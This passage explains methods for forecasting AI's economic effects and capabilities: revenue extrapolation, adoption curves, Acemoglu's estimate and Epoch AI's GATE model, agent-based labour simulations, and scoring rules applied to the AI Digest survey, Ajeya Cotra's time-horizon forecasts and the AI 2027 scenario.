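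Adoption takes time after AI becomes cheap enough, because clients have to hear about it and trust it. They may also need to reorganise their work, for example by training staff to write precise instructions and check results. Most jobs include tasks that AI still can't do, so automating part of a job may make the worker more productive instead of redundant.

Forecasts of effects have also been less stable than forecasts of capability. Sarma and colleagues note that between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

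### Extrapolating revenue

The most direct method is to extrapolate a measure of effects, such as AI companies' revenue. The AI Futures Project fitted the leading company's revenue to the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. If the index rises by ΔE points, revenue R becomes

R = R₀ × 10^(ΔE/15).

The group estimates that the index is rising 15 points a year, so the fit implies tenfold annual growth. Basing the forecast on capability instead of time lets it adjust if AI progress speeds up or slows down.

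The fit leaves out other drivers of revenue. Without improving its models, a company can earn more by using a larger share of its computing power to serve customers or by charging more for each unit of it. The group adds that even if these stayed constant, revenue might not grow exponentially with the index. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected a slowdown and used fivefold to sevenfold a year as its median range for current growth. If the index rises 15 points a year, revenue would then grow tenfold for every 18 to 21 points.

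The trend also can't continue for long. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the world's total pay for labour at about $50 trillion a year. If the leading company earned $60 billion a year (an invented figure) and its earnings grew tenfold for every 15 points, they would reach $50 trillion after 44 points, or in just under three years.

Revenue is a useful measure because customers are spending their own money, but it doesn't show what happens to workers. A dollar spent on AI may replace several dollars of wages, or pay for work that nobody would otherwise have done. Revenue could also fall after a price cut even as use of AI grows.

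### Adoption curves

The share of people or firms using a new technology usually follows an S-curve. The standard formula is

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r sets the speed, and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. As with time horizons, early data say little about the ceiling. The table shows two invented curves that both start at 1% and reach 2% a year later.

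| Year | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 14% | 24% |
| 8 | 19% | 63% |

In year 2 the curves are 0.15 percentage points apart. A random survey of 10,000 firms would have a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so it couldn't distinguish them. By year 8, one technology has nearly stopped spreading and the other is in most firms.

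How far AI has spread depends on whether we count users or spending. ChatGPT gained users very quickly, but spending on AI is still small compared with pay for the labour it might replace. OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in combined annual revenue in July 2026, which is about 0.2% of the world's pay for labour. We can't tell from growth at such a low level whether spending will level off at 2% or 20% of that pay.

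Forecasters can instead use the adoption curve of an older technology. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) bases its adoption timeline on the commercial web and cloud computing. The choice of precedent strongly affects the forecast, because electrification would imply a much slower timeline. AI also changes faster than most precedents did. A firm that rejected AI in 2025 because AI failed at most projects may have a good reason to buy it now, so the maximum level of adoption can rise while the forecaster is fitting the curve.

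### Acemoglu's task-based estimate

An adoption forecast alone is not enough to predict how much output will grow. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated this growth by multiplying the share of economic activity that AI would affect by the cost savings in that activity. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), an essay for Epoch AI, goes through the inputs to this calculation.

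1. Language models could affect about 20% of US tasks, measured by wages.

2. Automation would be worth its cost for 23% of those tasks. This figure came from a study of computer vision.

3. AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by about 30%. Since labour is roughly half of their total cost, the total saving would be 15%.

The gain in productivity is then 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 = 0.7% over ten years.

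The formula is a good approximation for small changes, and readers can substitute their own inputs. If AI affects 80% of tasks, automation is worthwhile for 80% of those, and the total saving is 40%, the gain rises to about 26%, or 2.3% a year for ten years. That would be a historic acceleration, but it is far below the growth of more than 20% a year that some simulations predict. Those simulations must therefore differ in more than having more optimistic values for the same three inputs.

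### How GATE gets from computing power to growth

In March 2025 Epoch AI released GATE, a simulation of the world economy in which AI gradually takes over labour. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop with four steps.

1. **Investment.** An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, AI chips, research on better chips and algorithms, and other capital such as buildings. The planner aims to make people as well off as possible over time. Better algorithms improve every chip already in use, while better chip designs help only new purchases.

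2. **Automation.** Larger training runs let AI do more tasks. The share of tasks AI can do starts to rise at one level of effective compute, C₁, and reaches 100% at a higher level, C₂. Between them it is

   f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₁)/(log C₂ − log C₁),

   where f₀ is the share at the start. Letting models compute for longer on each task can raise C somewhat.

3. **Production.** The remaining computing power runs "digital workers", who join human workers on the automated tasks. Output depends on the work done on all tasks and on the stock of capital.

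4. **Reinvestment.** Higher output pays for more chips and research, and the loop repeats.

The ratio of C₂ to C₁, which the paper calls the FLOP gap, largely determines how fast automation happens. With effective compute growing 17.5-fold a year, AI would take 6.4 years to go from the first level to the second if the gap were eight orders of magnitude, and 3.2 years if it were four. There is little evidence for either value.

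The next important parameter, ρ, sets how much the unautomated tasks hold back the rest. If AI writes a building's plans in a second but construction takes as long as before, the building isn't finished much sooner. GATE combines the amounts of work n on different tasks into total labour W with the formula

W = (average of n^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Because ρ is negative, the average depends mostly on the tasks with the least work. The default value of ρ is −0.65, and users can choose values from −5 to −0.2, with −5 making the bottleneck very strong.

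The next table applies GATE's production formula to an extreme case in which AI supplies unlimited labour on every task it can do. It shows how many times larger output becomes than with no automation, with capital held fixed. In the first column, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks at once, while in the other two they never move.

| Share of tasks automated | ρ = −0.65, workers move | ρ = −0.65, workers stay | ρ = −5, workers stay |
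|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.09 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 | 1.3 |

With the strongest bottleneck, automating half of all tasks raises output by only 9%, and nearly all the growth comes when AI can do almost everything. Potlogea and Ho found that in the GATE model, much stricter bottlenecks typically don't prevent a large acceleration. One reason must be that the model assumes AI will eventually automate every task, at which point the bottleneck disappears.

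### What GATE predicts and how far to trust it

With its default settings, GATE predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider this extremely unlikely. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated 50–70%.

They tried to make these results less extreme with three additions. In the first, AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less. In the second, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. In the third, displaced workers never change tasks. With all three included, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

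The default simulation also has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. The largest project that Potlogea and Ho mention, OpenAI's Stargate, was a $500 billion commitment. Adding the first two restrictions reduces AI investment only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho take the gap between simulated and actual investment as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but they accept that investors may know something the model leaves out. The second explanation deserves more weight, because GATE's planner knows how much computing power full automation will take, or at least that it may be possible, whereas real investors face competitors, regulators and the risk of losing everything.

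In *GATE* (2025), the post announcing its GATE model, Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions. The model assumes that AI can replace people at every task without extra equipment such as robots, which makes its projected growth too fast. It also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which makes projected growth too slow. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI calls the results conditional forecasts and says they don't represent its own view.

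Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, called the fixed value of ρ a significant limitation. AI that does routine work can make an experienced employee more valuable, but a later version might supervise or replace that employee. Golub thinks many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed across the economy.

GATE and Acemoglu's estimate differ mostly because of two assumptions. Acemoglu used a fixed list of tasks that AI could affect, while GATE lets the list grow until it includes every task. Acemoglu also counted only the savings on existing work. In GATE, companies can keep adding digital workers, and the extra output funds more of them, so growth can reach 20% a year.

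The jump in the Remote Labor Index is good evidence against assuming that the list of tasks AI can do is fixed. But neither that index nor any other capability score supports GATE's second assumption, that the economy can absorb digital workers as fast as companies can build the chips to run them. Acemoglu's formula with updated inputs is better for forecasting the next year or two. GATE is more useful for working out what would have to be true for growth to reach 10% or 20%.

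GATE can't forecast unemployment, because its workers either change tasks instantly or never. It also has no wages, prices or interest rates. These partly reflect what investors expect, so including them would have allowed an early check on the model.

### Simulating workers and firms one by one

An agent-based model replaces the single planner with many simulated people and firms, each following its own rules. A worker might apply for a few vacancies each month, and a firm might hire the applicant who offers the most output for the wage. The program applies these rules for each simulated month and counts how many people have jobs. In such a model, unemployment can rise just because displaced workers need time to find new work.

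In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70% as much as a human worker, and by 9.2 points when it cost the same. The rise was smaller with cheaper AI because it lowered firms' costs, so they sold more and expanded. At equal cost, no firm dismissed anyone, and the whole increase came from AI taking vacancies that people would have filled. If this is realistic, a forecaster who counts only layoffs could miss most of the effect.

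Fofanah ran each version 30 times, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 4.6 points for the first result. This interval reflects only chance differences between runs, not uncertainty about the hiring rules.

To test such rules, researchers have to compare a simulation with a real economy. *The Free-Market Algorithm* (2026) reports a test on Austria with simulated firms in 64 industries. The model uses a table of how much each industry buys from every other in one year to forecast the economy's growth in the next. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) explains that the model uses no data from the forecast year. The accompanying table gives the model's average errors in percentage points of growth, alongside those of the European Commission and WIFO, an Austrian research institute.

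| | Simulation | WIFO | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine years | 1.22 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| Years without a crisis | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

In ordinary years the simulation did slightly better than the best professional forecasters, even though it uses no past growth rates. Over all nine years it did worse, and forecasters cannot know in advance which years will be crises. The 2019 table, for instance, contained no sign of the pandemic. Rapid automation would resemble a crisis year because it would change what industries buy from each other and how many people they need. The test therefore supports using the model to forecast an economy whose structure is stable, but provides little evidence of how well it would forecast the effects of AI.

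A second test found a similar weakness. *Economic World Model* (2026) adjusted a simulation that uses learned household behaviour to match economic data from 2015 to 2019, then ran it on to 2025. On new random runs, its error was 1.31 for 2015 to 2019 and 3.70 for the later years. The adjustment reduced the error by 33% in the first period but only 17% in the second.

Some tests use simulated data instead of real outcomes. *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (2026) simulates automation in 464 US occupations. Since no real data exist for such an event, the study generated data from the model and checked whether a neural network could recover the settings used to generate them. This shows that the estimation method works when the model is right, but checking the model itself would require real data.

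Researchers have also begun to use language models to generate the behaviour of simulated people. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on labour, describes a simulation of 8.4 million New Yorkers whose overall behaviour the researchers checked against census and labour statistics. Such simulations can include people with different skills and beliefs, and can place them in situations that have never occurred. However, the simulated workers may reflect the language model's biases, and matching today's statistics doesn't show how real people would react to losing their jobs. The paper recommends these simulations mainly for generating and stress-testing hypotheses.

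### What will set the pace?

Erdil argues that anyone who starts from the tasks AI can do now will greatly underestimate its effects, because most of the future gains will come from tasks it can't do yet. Past forecasters made this mistake repeatedly. An influential 2013 study of automation assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out step by step. A 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics and image generation.

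For tasks that AI can't do yet, Erdil recommends reasoning from the human brain, which shows that such tasks are possible with a limited amount of computation. AI still lacks a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that finding one will take between 10^26 and 10^45 operations in total, and expects researchers to increase their cumulative computation about a thousandfold by 2030. That increase would cover three of the 15 to 19 orders of magnitude that may remain, which gives a roughly 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to about 10% to allow for errors in the reasoning. However, he thinks the true probability of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

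This is a good argument against fixed lists of tasks, but it is about what AI will be able to do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. In April 2025, two of them made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

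Kapoor and colleagues don't treat these obstacles as permanent, and want researchers to study how to make drug testing faster. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. This second argument is partly about capability, so better AI could close the gap even if organisations don't change.

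Low unemployment fits both views. It could mean that AI still can't do the tasks that matter most, or that it can but firms haven't reorganised to use it. The following observations would better distinguish the two views.

| Observation | If missing capabilities set the pace | If organisations set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Time between AI matching professionals at a task and most firms using it | Short, and shrinking as AI improves | Years, even when AI is cheap and reliable |
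| New and established firms with the same AI | Similar gains | Much larger gains in new firms, which can organise around AI from the start |
| Drug development | Trials get shorter as AI predicts their results better | Trials get shorter only where regulators change the rules |
| AI becomes good at open-ended work | Output rises soon afterwards | Output rises only after firms reorganise |

The most useful comparison is between new and established firms, because both can buy the same AI at the same time. If new firms produced far more per worker in the same line of business, a lack of AI capability couldn't explain why established firms lagged. A forecaster would still have to allow for new firms choosing the kinds of work that AI does best.

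Growth figures could test the more extreme forecasts. Even with all three restrictions, GATE predicts 12% growth when AI can do 40% of tasks. The Remote Labor Index has reached 41%, but it covers only freelance projects that people can do on a computer, so AI can probably do well under 40% of tasks in the economy as a whole. If AI could do 40% of all tasks, including physical ones, and world growth stayed near its usual 3% for several years, GATE would be wrong about how quickly capability turns into output.

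The answer may also differ between industries. Software companies can test code automatically and need few permits, so AI's abilities are more likely to be the limit there. In medicine, regulators and hospitals are more likely to set the pace. A forecaster can allow for this by estimating a separate delay for each industry and adding it to the date when AI can do the work.

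## Testing forecasts and combining methods

A forecaster who gives each of ten events a 70% chance expects about three of them not to happen, so a single outcome can't show whether 70% was a good estimate. Scoring rules give each forecast a score based on its outcome, and an analyst can average these scores over many forecasts to compare methods.

### Three scores

For a yes-or-no question, the usual choice is the Brier score,

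(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's average Brier score. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. Raising the forecast to 90% worsens the average to 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe.

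A forecast of a level or a date is a whole distribution, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to it. For every possible threshold, the distribution implies a probability that the outcome will fall below it. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds, which works out as

CRPS = average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|,

where y is the outcome and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term penalises distance from the outcome. The second gives some credit for admitting uncertainty.

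Suppose a forecaster gives a one-third chance each to time horizons of 16, 32 and 64 hours, which are one doubling apart. If the outcome is 32 hours, the forecast values are on average 0.67 doublings from it. Two random draws from the forecast differ by 0.89 doublings on average, and subtracting half of that gives a score of 0.67 − 0.44 = 0.22. If the outcome is 128 hours, the score is 2 − 0.44 = 1.56. A forecaster who predicted only 32 hours would score 0 in the first case and 2 in the second.

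Interval coverage is the simplest check. About 16 of twenty 80% intervals should contain the outcome. If only 11 do, the intervals are probably too narrow, because well-calibrated intervals would contain 11 or fewer outcomes only about 1% of the time if the outcomes were independent. But a forecaster could get exactly 80% coverage by giving 16 absurdly wide intervals and four absurdly narrow ones, so coverage should be used alongside a score like the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

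### Why one result proves little

Suppose one forecaster always answers 70% and another always answers 60% on questions where the true chance is 70%. The worse forecaster has a 30% chance of getting the better score on any one question. The better one leads by an average of only 0.01 in Brier score per question, and the standard deviation of that gap is about 0.09. The expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. ForecastBench, with 500 questions a round, can therefore rank language models and people, but a handful of questions about AI is too few.

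Hindcasts produce many results quickly, but they make a method look better than it is if the analyst uses knowledge that nobody had at the time. The simplest way to use such knowledge is to try many methods and report only the one that did best. If ten worthless methods each have an even chance of beating a simple benchmark on each of four tests, there is a 48% chance that at least one of them beats the benchmark on all four.

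Hindsight can also influence which technologies and curves are chosen for a test. Farmer and Lafond chose 53 technologies already knowing that they had kept getting cheaper. In Epoch AI's hindcasts of capability trends, the most accurate curve used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a split no forecaster would have proposed before reasoning models existed.

The data also change. When METR enlarged its test suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, leaving some out because they had been far from the frontier. A hindcast "from December 2025" should therefore use the file as it stood then, including the old scores and the error that METR fixed in March.

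A method can do well in a careful hindcast and still forecast the next period badly. Pimpale and colleagues found this when a method that had tested well fell 23 points short on one of its real forecasts. Forecasts that people recorded before the outcome are better evidence, and a few now exist for AI.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited them mostly through X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of these had five years or less. Half of all participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually inclined to expect fast progress.

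The table lists the numerical questions. RE-Bench scores a model on machine-learning research problems, with a score of 1 matching human experts, and Cybench consists of tasks from cybersecurity competitions. Revenue is annualised by multiplying the latest month's figure by 12.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
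| SWE-bench Verified | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Two starting values are ranges because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the forecasts were coming in. The near-perfect FrontierMath result was partly luck, because the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, and these errors cancelled.

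Forecasts for Cybench were clearly too low. Many of the forecasters who explained their answers either thought the test was hard and didn't extrapolate from past scores, or expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were good at cyberattacks. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were somewhat too high, and some forecasters assumed that scores would rise quickly along the steep part of an S-curve to about 90%.

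Revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast. The starting figure that AI Digest supplied was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. This accounts for roughly half of the miss on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from faster growth than expected. Revenue grew 4.8-fold over the year, while many participants had assumed it would double or triple. The median forecast for public concern about technology was about three times the outcome. That miss was proportionally larger, but many participants may have just picked a round number.

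Participants also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in four areas. It did so for cybersecurity (median forecast 60%), model autonomy (65%), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (30%). The fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that area from its framework. The Brier scores for the other three are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. This is weak evidence because there are only three questions and all of them depend on one company's decisions.

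Across all seven numerical questions, 77% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome. That is close to the intended 80%, but it is based on about 900 opinions on only seven outcomes. Fewer than half of the participants gave intervals, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The OSWorld figure may be out of date, because Epoch AI later raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%.

The survey supports using benchmark trends for forecasts one year ahead, at least among people who follow AI closely. It provides little evidence about whose longer-term view is right. Participants who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 scored about the same on the research benchmarks as those who expected a longer wait, with no statistically significant difference.

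### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey. In January she forecast a median of 24 hours for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. In March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported a figure of 27 hours in November.

A bell curve fitted to her January percentiles on a logarithmic scale has a CRPS of 0.21 doublings for an outcome of 27 hours, which is about as good as a distribution of that width can get. Her March guess had no range, so we can score it only by its distance from the outcome. Even if we take it as exactly 100 hours, it was 1.9 doublings too high.

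METR's 12-hour estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was weaker evidence for Cotra's change of forecast than it looked, because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her January forecast had the horizon growing from about five hours in late November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of 2026. That meant doubling every 5.8 months and implied about 7 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, which is inside METR's interval, so the measurement didn't contradict the forecast. Cotra said she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. She relied more on Opus 4.6 having solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and on reports of AI agents finishing well-specified projects that would take people weeks.

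It is too early to call the January forecast a success, because METR revised its tasks two weeks after she made it and again before the November measurement. The midpoint between 24 and 100 hours on a logarithmic scale is 49 hours, which is 1.8 times the November figure. If the best models would have reached more than 49 hours on the old tasks, the March guess was closer. A discrepancy of that size is quite possible, since ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. Her March guess was also explicitly about the kind of software tasks METR had then, and she doubted that METR could build enough long ones to measure the answer.

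The forecast would have been easier to score if it had included the version of the test and a rule for what to do if METR replaced it.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes the future month by month, so readers can compare it with events. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress had been roughly 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. At 75%, the 16 months since publication in April 2025 would have brought 12 months of the scenario's progress.

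The group considered the early 2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, very accurate and the mid-2026 chapter less accurate. In the scenario, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects and makes computing power a top priority, which apparently has not happened. The leading American company in the scenario is also secure against professional cybercriminals and disgruntled employees, a standard the group does not think OpenAI or Anthropic has met. The scenario's largest numerical error was overestimating public attention to AI, as the AI Digest participants had also done.

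An average pace can hide slow progress on the most important measure. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and in an earlier grading this speed-up had reached only 17% of the predicted value, while overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Benchmark scores and data centres had raised the average. By November, Lifland and colleagues put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Much of this change is probably due to the difficulty of measuring the speed-up.

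The people who made the predictions also assigned all these grades. They chose the measures and the averaging method, and in August they removed some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping research when the scenario began, which changed the grade for that measure. None of this shows bias, and the group published its failures. But the 70–90% range depends on the grader's choices, so it would be useful for someone else to grade the predictions too.

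Two outsiders have reached very different conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the predictions for August 2025, which had the least time to go wrong, had essentially come true by the end of September, and it put progress about one month behind schedule. Five months of predicted progress had therefore taken six, which is 83% of the predicted pace and is consistent with the group's own range.

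Naam, by contrast, calculated that at 80% success the scenario's time horizons were 111 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times those in Google's. Even if real-world horizons had not grown at all since April 2025, a four-month doubling time would have opened only a 30-fold gap by November 2026. Much of the difference must therefore have existed from the start, because real work is messier than test tasks. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied.

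A better arrangement would be to fix the measures and their weights on the day of publication, and have someone else do the grading.

### Experts and trend lines in energy

Nobody has yet compared the accuracy of expert judgment and formal models over a decade of AI progress. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) did so for energy in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They took expert forecasts of the costs of six technologies, used Moore's law and Wright's law to generate model forecasts from the same kind of starting point, and compared both with the actual costs in 2019.

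The models did better than the experts overall. Their medians were closer to the real costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. Experts also tended to give narrower ranges for 2030. But nearly all the forecasts from both models and experts underestimated progress, probably because government policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector.

For AI, this supports starting from a trend line with a properly calculated margin of error and asking anyone who departs from it for a specific reason. The support is limited because the evidence covers only six technologies in one sector, their costs are easier to measure than AI capability, and the model forecasts were hindcasts. The shared error may be the more useful finding, because averaging expert and model forecasts can't remove the error when both miss in the same direction.

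### Mixing methods

A forecaster can combine different methods in the same way as rival curves, with a weighted mixture of their probabilities. Suppose three methods give a 70%, 50% and 20% chance that a milestone arrives by the end of 2028, and the forecaster gives them weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The combined probability is

0.5 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 54%.

With simulations, the forecaster can simply take half of the runs from the first method, 30% from the second and 20% from the third.

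Averaging the forecast dates loses information. If one method gives a mean wait of 24 months and another gives 48, each with a standard deviation of 6 months, the average is 36 months, which is unlikely under either method. An equal mixture of the two distributions has the same mean, but its standard deviation is √(6² + 12²) ≈ 13.4 months, because it includes both the disagreement between the methods and the uncertainty within each.

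For yes-or-no questions, a mixture's Brier score (lower is better) is never worse than the average score of its components. If two methods give probabilities of 80% and 40%, an equally weighted mixture assigns 60%. If the event happens, the mixture scores 0.16 and the two methods average 0.20. If it doesn't, the mixture scores 0.36 and the methods average 0.40. The mixture can still score worse than the better method, but forecasters seldom know in advance which method will be better.

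It makes sense to weight methods by their past scores, but a few resolved questions are weak evidence of skill, so the weights should start nearly equal and change slowly. Related methods should share a weight. If three trend lines use METR's data and one forecast uses revenue, giving each a quarter of the weight would give METR's data three-quarters. The forecaster could instead give each source half the weight, then split METR's half among the three trend lines.

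A combined forecast can include the forecaster's own judgment. Eli Lifland expected *AI 2027*'s simulation to have flaws he hadn't found, so he set his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's December 2028. In August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. By November he expected a more advanced milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, to arrive in 2027, which would make the model's date the better one. Both assessments are tentative until the superhuman coder arrives or the dates pass.

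### When agreement means little

The AI Futures Project's three methods gave Daniel Kokotajlo nearly the same date for Automated Coder. He said this made him slightly more confident because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results.

The methods based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all use inputs chosen by Kokotajlo and rely on the same simulation. Each method estimates only how much effective compute Automated Coder requires, and the simulation then calculates when a company will have that much. If the simulation overestimates how fast computing power grows, all three dates will be too early. The uplift and revenue inputs also both drew on Anthropic's figures, and Kokotajlo's general sense of how close AI is to automating coding could have influenced his guesses for all three methods.

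The fourth source of support he cited was a projection that Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of *AI 2027*'s pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. But Kokotajlo helped write and grade the scenario, and revenue is one of the measures in the grade.

As with language models, averaging helps much less when the errors are correlated. If three methods each have a typical error of 12 months and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 6.9 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still has a typical error of 11.2 months.

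Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion about confidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks a date is 50% likely to be about right. If independent teams would agree on the date 60% of the time when it was right and 15% of the time when it was wrong, their agreement raises the probability to 80%. If one modeller's methods would agree on it 60% of the time when it was right and 50% of the time when it was wrong, the probability rises only to about 55%. These numbers are invented, but the three anchors are closer to the second case.

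Agreement between methods is more informative when a different person sets the inputs for each method without seeing the others' choices. Forecasters can also remove a source that several methods use, such as Anthropic's staff surveys, and see which forecast dates change.

### Choosing a technique

The table matches common forecasting tasks to techniques. The warning signs are things a forecaster can check before the outcome is known.

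| Task | Technique | Main risk | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's benchmark score or time horizon | Trend line with a random-walk interval | The test reaches its ceiling or its tasks change | The best models pass nearly every task, or the publisher announces a new version |
| Progress if growth in computing power slows | Scaling law with a forecast of compute | Crediting compute with gains that came from elsewhere | Performance speeds up while compute growth stays the same |
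| A milestone with no past values, such as AGI | Semi-informative prior | The choice of reference class decides the answer | Other reasonable classes change the probability several-fold |
| Deciding between rival trends as data arrive | Bayesian updating | The true trend is not on the list | The new data are improbable under every hypothesis |
| Many short-range questions about events | Language models, averaged | Copied market prices and shared errors | Forecasts change sharply when the price is removed |
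| When AI will automate AI research | Simulation | One unmeasured input decides the date | Plausible values of that input give dates many years apart |
| Effects on jobs and output | Adoption curve or economic model, with a delay for each industry | Treating what AI can do as what firms use it for | Capability scores jump while spending and employment hardly move |
| One overall date from several methods | Weighted mixture | Shared data, equations or modeller | Changing one source moves every method's date |
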